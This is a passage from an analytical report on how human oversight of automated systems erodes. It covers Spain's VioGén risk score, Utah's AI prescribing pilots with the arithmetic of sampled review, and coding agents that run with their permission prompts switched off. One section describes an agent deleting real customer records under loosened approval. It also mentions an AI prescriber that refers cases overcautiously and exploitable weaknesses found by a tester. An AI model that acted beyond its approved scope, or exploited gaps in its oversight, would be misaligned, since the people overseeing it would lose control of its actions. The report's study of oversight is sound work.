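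Human changes to the score have not always helped. Del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes a case in which the software rated a woman's risk as low and officers, without further enquiries, changed it to "not appreciated", which was then the lowest level. In September 2020 Spain's National Court ruled against the interior ministry over the poor protection she had received.

The 2025 instruction abolished the "not appreciated" level. The ministry acknowledged that the name did not fit cases that sometimes ended in serious assaults. A New York Times investigation, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, had reported that about 8% of women at that level and 14% of those at low risk said they had been harmed again. It also found that, of 98 women whose killings were examined in a judicial review, 55 had been rated at one of these two levels. *AI that suggests solutions* (Sanz Gallardo, 2026) gives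 this as 55 of 247, but 247 was the total number of women killed after an assessment.

The score seems to separate higher risks from lower ones. About 85% of active cases were in the lowest-risk groups in November 2024. If that share was typical of earlier years and the levels were unrelated to risk, about 83 of the 98 killings would have been in those groups. The actual number was 55. The score still put more than half of the women killed in the groups that get the least protection.

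The reform has not moved many women out of the low-risk group. The Ministerio del Interior's *Sistema de seguimiento integral en los casos de Violencia de Género* (2025) puts 85% of active cases at low risk in October 2025, and the share was still 84% in August 2026. Madrid's regional government asked for an urgent review in October 2026 because only 1% of active cases were at high or extreme risk, as López Quiroga (2026) reports in *Madrid pide revisar VioGén y sus algoritmos*. Police could not guard 100,000 women around the clock, so a small group at these levels is not in itself an error. Whether that group includes the women in most danger matters more, and the percentage does not measure that.

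### Six steps from advice to decision

The creep from advice to decision can be broken into six steps, each of which makes it a little harder for a person to depart from the software's advice. In VioGén, the evidence is stronger for some steps than for others.

| Step | Documented for VioGén | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| The score arrives first | Officers see the automatic level before deciding whether to change it | Seeing it changes their opinion |
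| Accepting takes less effort than departing | The level stands unless an officer raises it | The difference in effort affects many decisions |
| Departures must be justified | A higher level must rest on signs outside the form | This condition discourages officers |
| Resources follow the score | Every level has compulsory protection | Officers hold back to avoid the extra work |
| Staffing assumes quick agreement | Specialist staff have been scarce | Managers rely on officers agreeing quickly |
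| Skill fades | No direct measurement | Officers judge risk less well than they would without the software |

Research in other fields supports the inference about the first step. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. But an officer using VioGén has usually interviewed the woman and answered dozens of questions before the risk level appears, so the officer probably has an opinion already.

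An officer can raise a level only because of a sign from outside the form. Thinking that the software gives too little weight to a threat recorded on the form does not meet that condition. The officer also cannot check how much weight the threat received. AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) reports that the exact formula was withheld, and Sanz Gallardo still lists this secrecy among the main criticisms.

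Improving the form could therefore narrow the officer's discretion. On 1 December 2026 the interior minister announced a new assessment with indicators such as digital harassment and economic control, according to RTVE's *Maslaska defiende que la violencia machista es una "realidad"* (2026). The ministry is drawing up the new protocol after analysing dozens of murders and attempted murders, but the next government will have to introduce it, as Borraz (2026) reports in *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén*. At present, an officer who notices that a man controls his partner's bank account may be able to cite this as a reason to raise the risk level. Once the form includes it, the formula will determine how much it counts, unless the rule on raising levels also changes. The change may still be worthwhile, because officers would check for economic control in every case, not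 only when they happen to notice it.

The link between the score and resources is the best-documented step. If officers raised 5% of the low-risk cases to medium, about 4,450 more women would qualify for medium-level protection, an increase of 27% in that group. Police would have to reassess each of them two or three times as often. When a unit cannot provide the required protection, the instruction requires officers to inform their superiors and record the problem, but it does not guarantee them more staff.

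The ministry chose this link deliberately, so the link alone is not creep. Compulsory measures also protect women when a busy station might otherwise do less. But raising a level commits officers to a fixed set of extra measures, which may discourage them from using that power, and the ministry did not decide that they should use it rarely.

There is evidence that staff were scarce, but not of what managers expected. According to the AlgorithmWatch article reprinted by reframe[Tech], the Guardia Civil's specialist teams for women and children had 654 agents in 2017, fewer than one per police station. The 2004 law behind VioGén had called for teams that included psychologists, social workers and forensic doctors, but austerity after 2008 sharply cut back efforts to create them.

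Judges may still find it hard to get a second opinion. When the answers suggest a raised risk of very serious or lethal violence, the software adds a notice to the judge recommending an expert forensic assessment. Baena reports 14,046 active cases of this kind, 12,915 of them at only medium risk. But Bolaños (2026), in *Las unidades de valoración de víctimas de violencia de género están saturadas*, reports that the units that assess victims are overloaded or do not yet exist. If the expert assessment comes late or never, the judge has to rely more heavily on the police score.

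The loss of skill is the least certain step. Officers still interview victims and look for evidence, which should preserve part of their judgement. Finding out whether they have become worse at estimating risk would require testing them without the software and, preferably, comparing the results with earlier ones.

### Reading the 95% figure

Several sources give the figure of 95%, but they may all depend on one measurement. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*, in the version that reframe[Tech] reprinted, attributes it to a 2014 study. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* gives the same percentage. Eticas examined the system from outside because the ministry did not act on its offer of an internal audit. The New York Times attributes its figure to officials.

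If the number does come from 2014, it predates three revisions of the protocol. The ministry's statistical tables list cases by level, province and the woman's age, but do not show which levels an officer raised. The 95% figure is therefore weak evidence about how officers use the version introduced in 2025.

Sanz Gallardo concludes from this figure that human oversight has become a formality. That may be true, but near-total agreement could also mean that the software is good. Officers cannot lower a level they think is too high, so their disagreement looks like acceptance. They also influence the result through their answers. An officer who expects serious violence might change a doubtful "don't know" to "yes", which would raise the level without any recorded override.

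Two police stations could have the same acceptance rate but differ widely in how many low scores they catch. In a hypothetical example, each station handles 1,000 cases and raises the risk level in 50, so each accepts 95% of the scores. Experts then reassess all the cases independently. At the first station, they find 60 levels that were too low, of which officers had raised 45, or three-quarters. At the second, they find 200, of which officers had raised only 20, or a tenth. The other 30 increases at the second station were unnecessary.

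To find creep, the ministry would also need to measure change over time. It could publish how often officers raise the software's risk levels each year, by risk level and police unit, and check whether that share falls as the caseload grows. Officers at some stations could also record their own estimate before they see the software's level. If their estimates often differed from that level but they rarely changed it, they would be deferring to the software.

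Counting later attacks would not be enough to show whether an officer was right to raise a woman's risk level. If nobody attacks her, the officer may have been wrong about the risk, or the extra protection may have worked. Having independent assessors review the original files avoids part of this problem.

Spain's Transparency Council has given the ministry ten days to hand over records of technical incidents in both versions of VioGén, according to *Interior se ve obligado a revelar los fallos del sistema* (Sánchez, 2026). If made public, the records could show when the software malfunctioned, but they would reveal little about cases where it worked as designed and an officer should have overruled it.

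Women can catch some errors in their own assessments, but Eticas found that only 35% of women knew their risk score. The 2025 instruction requires police to tell each woman her level and the main indicators behind it, which gives her a chance to point out a wrong answer or a missing fact. This safeguard helps only women already known to the police. AIthropology Lab's *Quién carga con la prueba* (2026) reports that partners or former partners had killed 47 women in Spain that year by 23 November, and that 34 of these cases had no earlier complaint on record.

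### When the score is the decision

European data protection law has also had to address when advice becomes a decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives banks a computed estimate of how likely a person is to repay a loan. When a woman who had been refused credit asked how it had scored her, SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the law would have a gap, because the agency could say that it decided nothing and the bank could not explain the score. The ruling does not settle the status of VioGén, since a separate law governs most police data. But its test is still useful for judging how much a score determines what happens next. VioGén's score has a very strong influence because the protection that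 follows from it is compulsory.

In Poland, staff changed a computer's profiling of unemployed people even less often. From 2014 a computer used a questionnaire to place each jobseeker in one of three profiles, which determined what help a labour office could offer. Staff could change the profile, but *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) reported that they did so in only 0.58% of cases. The Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 2018 that the government should have set the rules for profiling in a statute, not a ministerial regulation, and Poland abolished the system in 2019.

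The Polish rate was already that low within about a year of the system's introduction, which left little time for skills to fade. If staff were deferring to the computer, they did so almost from the start, and that would call for a different remedy than gradual drift. Refresher training might help people who have lost a skill, but would do little for a clerk who has the skill but lacks the time or encouragement to use it. As with VioGén, the rate does not show how many of the profiles were wrong.

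### Coding agents and deliberate loosening

People who use AI agents to write software often knowingly give up approval by turning off the agent's requests for permission to run commands or change files. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of its agent Claude Code chose full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with about 750 sessions of experience. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work in response to a message), compared with 5% for new users.

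These users seem to be moving from approving actions to monitoring them. The rise in interruptions suggests that they have not simply stopped paying attention. However, people who stay for 750 sessions may have differed from the others from the start, and an agent with more freedom may give its users more reasons to interrupt. Neither percentage shows what share of the agent's harmful actions users stop in time.

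A user who turns on automatic approval has made a decision, so this is not creep in the strict sense. A user who has checked hundreds of an agent's changes in a test project, where every mistake is easy to undo, may have good reason to let it run. The decision is less sound if the user only wanted to stop the approval requests. Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers come to treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. They also warn that poor oversight could reinforce itself if model developers train later models on users' feedback. VioGén does not have that risk because its formula does not learn.

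A deliberate choice can still turn into creep if the setting stays the same while circumstances change. If the user later connects the same agent to a database of real customers and leaves automatic approval on, the agent can delete customer records without asking, even though nobody decided to allow that. The user's employer may not know either, and may still have a policy that a person approves every change. One way to prevent this is to limit each permission to a particular project and make it expire when the agent gains new access. Another is to set the conditions for loosening oversight in advance, as a pilot program for prescribing in Utah does by number of patients.

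## Utah's AI prescriptions: approval first, review later

In October 2026 the company Nolla Health began a pilot in Utah in which AI prescribes acne treatments to adults without an office visit. At first a doctor must approve each prescription. Later phases replace approval with after-the-fact review, first of every prescription and then of a sample. This loosening is planned, unlike the drift in VioGén. The published terms let readers work out what each phase can show about the system's errors.

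### From approval to sampling in three phases

Nolla's app analyses facial photographs and medical information from the patient, then selects from a set of pre-approved treatments. The *Frequently Asked Questions* from Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which runs the pilots, gives tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid as examples, all applied to the skin. The app may not prescribe oral drugs, hormones or controlled substances. It also has "hard stops", rules that block a case or send it to a doctor if, for example, the patient is under 18, is pregnant or has severe acne.

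According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the next phase, which covers 500 patients (or 400 if that number includes the first 100), the app issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them each day, after they are issued. Physicians then check a weekly sample until the pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

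The Office's own description has stricter checks at the start and slower reviews later. At first, two independent physicians approve each prescription. Later reviews are weekly, and the final phase has monthly audits of at least 10% of cases. With weekly reviews, a patient prescribed the wrong cream might use it for a week, compared with a day under the other description.

Utah had already tried three phases with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions that a clinician wrote earlier. The program covers 191 drugs, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The AI may not change a dose or start a new drug. The terms are in Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed in October 2025 despite its title. A third company,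 Legion Health, renews psychiatric prescriptions under terms described in TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*.

| | Nolla | Doctronic | Legion Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every prescription | First 100 patients | First 250 patients, later changed to 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs | First 250 requests |
| After-the-fact review of every prescription | 500 patients | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 cases |
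| After-the-fact review of a sample | Weekly | Monthly, 5–10% of renewals | Continuing |
| Agreement with doctors needed to advance | At least 95% | No figure in the original agreement | Over 98%, then over 99% |

### What restores approval, and who answers for harm

Nolla must report any critical system failure, data breach or severe adverse event to the state within 24 hours. Automatic prescribing then stops, and physicians go back to reviewing every prescription. Doctronic's original agreement has no such automatic step. If Doctronic fails to meet its obligations, the Office can demand fuller reports and a plan to fix the problem, and the agreement lapses if the plan is inadequate. Either side can also end the agreement at any time, for any reason.

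The triggers in Nolla's pilot are all sudden events that somebody has to notice. A gradual rise in wrong prescriptions from 1% to 4% is not a trigger, so approval would return only if reviewers detected the rise and the Office decided to act.

The state has protected patients' right to compensation fairly well. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla's terms of service from disclaiming liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output. The company must either self-insure or carry insurance that covers the AI, and every prescription is issued under a supervising physician's licence.

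The risk to that physician is less clear. In Doctronic's agreement, the state's licensing division promises not to enforce certain rules on professional conduct against a provider who only lets the AI renew prescriptions under their name and has no direct contact with the patient. The Office nonetheless says that licensing standards for clinicians are "untouched". An injured patient can still sue, but the state has given up one of its usual ways of making prescribers careful. TechRepublic mentions a *JAMA Health Forum* analysis that also found accountability in the Doctronic pilot unresolved.

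Utah also cannot waive federal law. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's pilot raises the question of whether the app is a medical device and, if so, whether it needed FDA review before launch.

### Early results from the renewal pilot

About three months after Doctronic's launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. A clinician still had to approve every prescription renewal. Where clinicians had disagreed with the AI, the company rated the risk as "minor-to-moderate" at worst. An outside test found weaknesses that a determined user might exploit, and the Office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

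The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician, according to TechTarget. According to slides from the State of Utah, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other, and the AI was generally overcautious, which the state counts as good. Overcaution is safer than too little caution, but it limits the savings, because doctors would still have to handle more than a quarter of requests after they stopped approving each renewal in advance.

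In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter calling for the pilot to be suspended, which the Utah Department of Commerce answered in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations* reports that the board had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and that the Office replied that physicians were still reviewing every recommendation. The reply addressed the immediate danger but not the later phases, in which physicians would no longer review every recommendation.

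The Office has since tightened the terms. It removed the heart-rhythm drug flecainide and the headache drug butalbital from Doctronic's list. It also raised the threshold for ending approval from 250 prescriptions in total to 250 in each group of drugs.

### What a run of correct prescriptions shows

Suppose physicians check Nolla's first 100 prescriptions and find no errors. If the true error rate is *p* and errors occur independently, the probability of seeing none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest error rate consistent with the result at 95% confidence, which is about 3% for 100 cases.

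That calculation assumes the physicians catch every error. If they catch a share *c*, they find errors at a rate of only *pc*, so the limit has to be divided by *c*.

| Cases in which reviewers find no error | Highest plausible error rate, if they catch every error | If they catch 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.9% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% |

The approval phase can therefore expose a bad system but cannot show that a system is very safe. A system with a 3% error rate would issue about 15 wrong prescriptions to the next 500 patients, all before anyone reviewed them.

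Nolla could advance even if physicians disagreed with five of the first 100 prescriptions. That would just meet the 95% standard, although the true rate of disagreement could be as high as 10%. The company already reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the app's recommendations in earlier use, but that figure doesn't show whether the others were slightly unusual or dangerous.

The test for the hard stops is even weaker. The Office requires that the app miss none, but few patients may trigger one. If only five of the first 100 were pregnant and the app stopped all five, it could still miss up to 45% of pregnant patients. Invented patients are a better way to test such rules, since a tester can submit hundreds without risk. The application process described in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* includes such tests before launch.

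The same arithmetic supports the change to Doctronic's terms. Among 250 renewals of all kinds, perhaps only ten would be for heart-rhythm drugs. Even if all ten decisions were correct, the error rate in that group could still be 26%, however good the overall record looks.

Agreement with doctors is also an imperfect measure of whether the AI is right. If two dermatologists working separately would choose different creams for 8% of patients, an AI as good as either of them might agree with a dermatologist only 92% of the time and fail Nolla's test. But a reviewer who sees the AI's choice first may accept a prescription they would not have written. The 98% and 99% thresholds therefore probably test whether doctors find the AI's decision acceptable, not whether they would have made it themselves. The Office sensibly expects companies to publish how often reviewers disagree with the AI and with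 each other.

### What a weekly sample can find

In the final phase, physicians review only some of the prescriptions. A random sample of *n* cases contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Replacing *p* with *pc* again accounts for errors that reviewers miss.

| Cases sampled each week | 1% wrong, reviewer catches every error | 1% wrong, reviewer catches 60% | 5% wrong, reviewer catches every error | 5% wrong, reviewer catches 60% |
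|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 6% | 40% | 26% |
| 20 | 18% | 11% | 64% | 46% |
| 50 | 39% | 26% | 92% | 78% |
| 100 | 63% | 45% | 99% | 95% |

Suppose the app issues 200 prescriptions a week and 1% of them are wrong. A reviewer who checks 20 a week and catches 60% of the errors among them will find an error in only about one week in nine. On average, the app will have issued about 18 wrong prescriptions by the time the reviewer finds the first one. A small sample is much better at revealing a sudden failure. If an update raised the error rate to 5%, the same reviewer would probably notice within two or three weeks.

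The number of cases in the sample matters much more than the percentage. With the same reviewer and error rate, a 10% sample finds an error in about 3% of weeks if the app issues 50 prescriptions a week, and in 95% of weeks if it issues 5,000. A 10% minimum is therefore weakest in a small pilot, where reviewing every prescription would take the least work. Utah could require a minimum number of cases as well as a minimum percentage.

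### What a later reviewer can and cannot do

A doctor who approves a prescription has little more information than the app had. A reviewer some weeks later could also find out whether the acne cleared, the cream irritated the skin or the patient went to another doctor. If the app mistook rosacea for acne, the diagnosis might look plausible from the photographs on the first day, and the mistake would become clear only when the treatment failed. A reviewer reading a month of cases together might also notice that the app does worse with photographs taken in poor light.

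Later review also avoids delay, but this matters little for acne, which can usually wait a day. By the threshold used earlier to compare approval with later review, neither has a strong advantage here, because most of the harm is reversible and the delay does little damage. The larger gain is doctors' time, which they can spend on patients the app refers to them. Avoiding delay matters more for renewals, since someone may run out of blood-pressure tablets while waiting.

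Later review can come too late to prevent harm. If the app misses a pregnancy, the patient may use a drug she is not allowed under the pilot's rules before a doctor reviews the prescription. With daily reviews, a doctor might be able to cancel the prescription before she collects it, but weekly reviews would probably come after that.

Whether later review can replace approval depends first on how reversible the harm is. A patient can usually stop using an acne cream without lasting damage. But Doctronic's list includes apixaban, which prevents blood clots, and a wrong renewal could contribute to a bleed that later review cannot undo. The same three phases therefore suit acne creams better than some of the drugs Utah first used them for.

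Reviewers also have to be able to see the errors. A patient whom the app wrongly turned away has no prescription to review, but Doctronic must report how many requests its AI denied and how often physicians agreed with the denials they reviewed. Someone who receives a useless cream may stop using it without complaining, so reviewers would have to ask patients how they did instead of waiting for complaints.

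The sample has to be random, or the calculations above don't apply. Doctronic's agreement promises a "structured sampling approach", which could mean almost any method of selection. It would be safer for someone outside the company to draw the sample and review part of it, especially as Nolla's chief medical adviser is also one of the physicians overseeing its pilot. The Office says that independent auditors will examine records of the AI's decisions with patients' identities removed.

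Finally, reviewers' findings must lead to corrections for both the patient and the system. If a reviewer records a wrong prescription for the statistics but contacts nobody, the patient still has the wrong drug. If the company corrects only that prescription, the app may repeat the mistake. A reviewer who checks 10% of prescriptions and catches 60% of the errors in them finds only about one in 17 of the app's errors, so the company should search all its earlier prescriptions for the same mistake.

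### Random checks before German tax assessments

Germany's tax offices use a different combination, in which software may decide a case alone but officials always check some cases beforehand. Since 2017 the Fiscal Code has allowed them to issue tax assessments entirely by computer. Section 88(5) requires the software that screens tax returns to select a sufficient number at random for officials to examine fully. Officials must also examine the returns the software flags, and can select others themselves. Taxpayers can ask for human attention by filling in a field for information they think the software cannot assess.

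The random checks can reveal errors that the software's designers did not anticipate, which its own flags would miss. Utah's pilots also send flagged cases to a doctor throughout, but after the approval phase nobody checks a random selection before the prescriptions go out. After that phase, Nolla could still hold back one prescription in 20 at random for approval. Those patients would wait a little longer, but physicians could stop any errors they found before patients were harmed, and the state could keep estimating the error rate. Later review would still be needed to learn how treatments turned out.

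The German law also has a weakness, which is that outsiders cannot calculate how likely its random checks are to reveal a fault. The law does not define "enough", and it bars tax offices from publishing software details that might help people evade tax.

### What reviewers need

All these calculations depend on *c*, the share of errors that reviewers catch, which may fall as the work becomes monotonous. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight university tutors who did similar periodic checks for three months. An AI assistant helped 159 statistics students with exercises, and each tutor read at least five of its conversations a week and commented on its behaviour. The researchers sat in on twelve weekly meetings, held two workshops and gave out four questionnaires.

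The workload was manageable, but the tutors found the task repetitive and did not know whether their comments had any effect. For most of the study the comments had none, because the lecturer wanted to check their quality before letting them alter the assistant. The tutors also lacked a shared standard. One realised that they had treated the same thing as a problem in one conversation and as the opposite in another. In Utah, this kind of inconsistency would make an agreement rate hard to interpret.

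In the ninth week the researchers changed the software so that tutors could choose which conversations to read, discuss them with colleagues, receive feedback on their comments and send messages to students. The researchers also used the tutors' earlier comments to revise the assistant's instructions. Tutors liked choosing and sharing conversations, and all but one reported a greater sense of mastery. But they remained unsure whether their work made a difference. Faas and colleagues attribute this uncertainty to the lack of a regular connection between comments and changes in the assistant, not to the screen design.

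The study had only eight tutors, who checked study advice, a very different task from checking prescriptions, and it did not measure how many errors they caught. Even so, it suggests that a company should tell its reviewers what happened to the patient and the software after each error they reported. This would take little effort, and the sampling phase is pointless if the company does nothing about the errors reviewers report.

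The tutors' favourite improvement, letting reviewers choose their own cases, conflicts with the need for random samples because reviewers will tend to choose the interesting ones. A company could first give each doctor a fixed random set, then let them pick more cases, and use only the random set to estimate the error rate.

It could also measure *c* directly by mixing invented cases that contain known errors into the random set. Because the cases are invented, a missed error cannot harm anyone, as one planted among live approvals could. The errors a reviewer misses would also show how far to trust that reviewer's other results.
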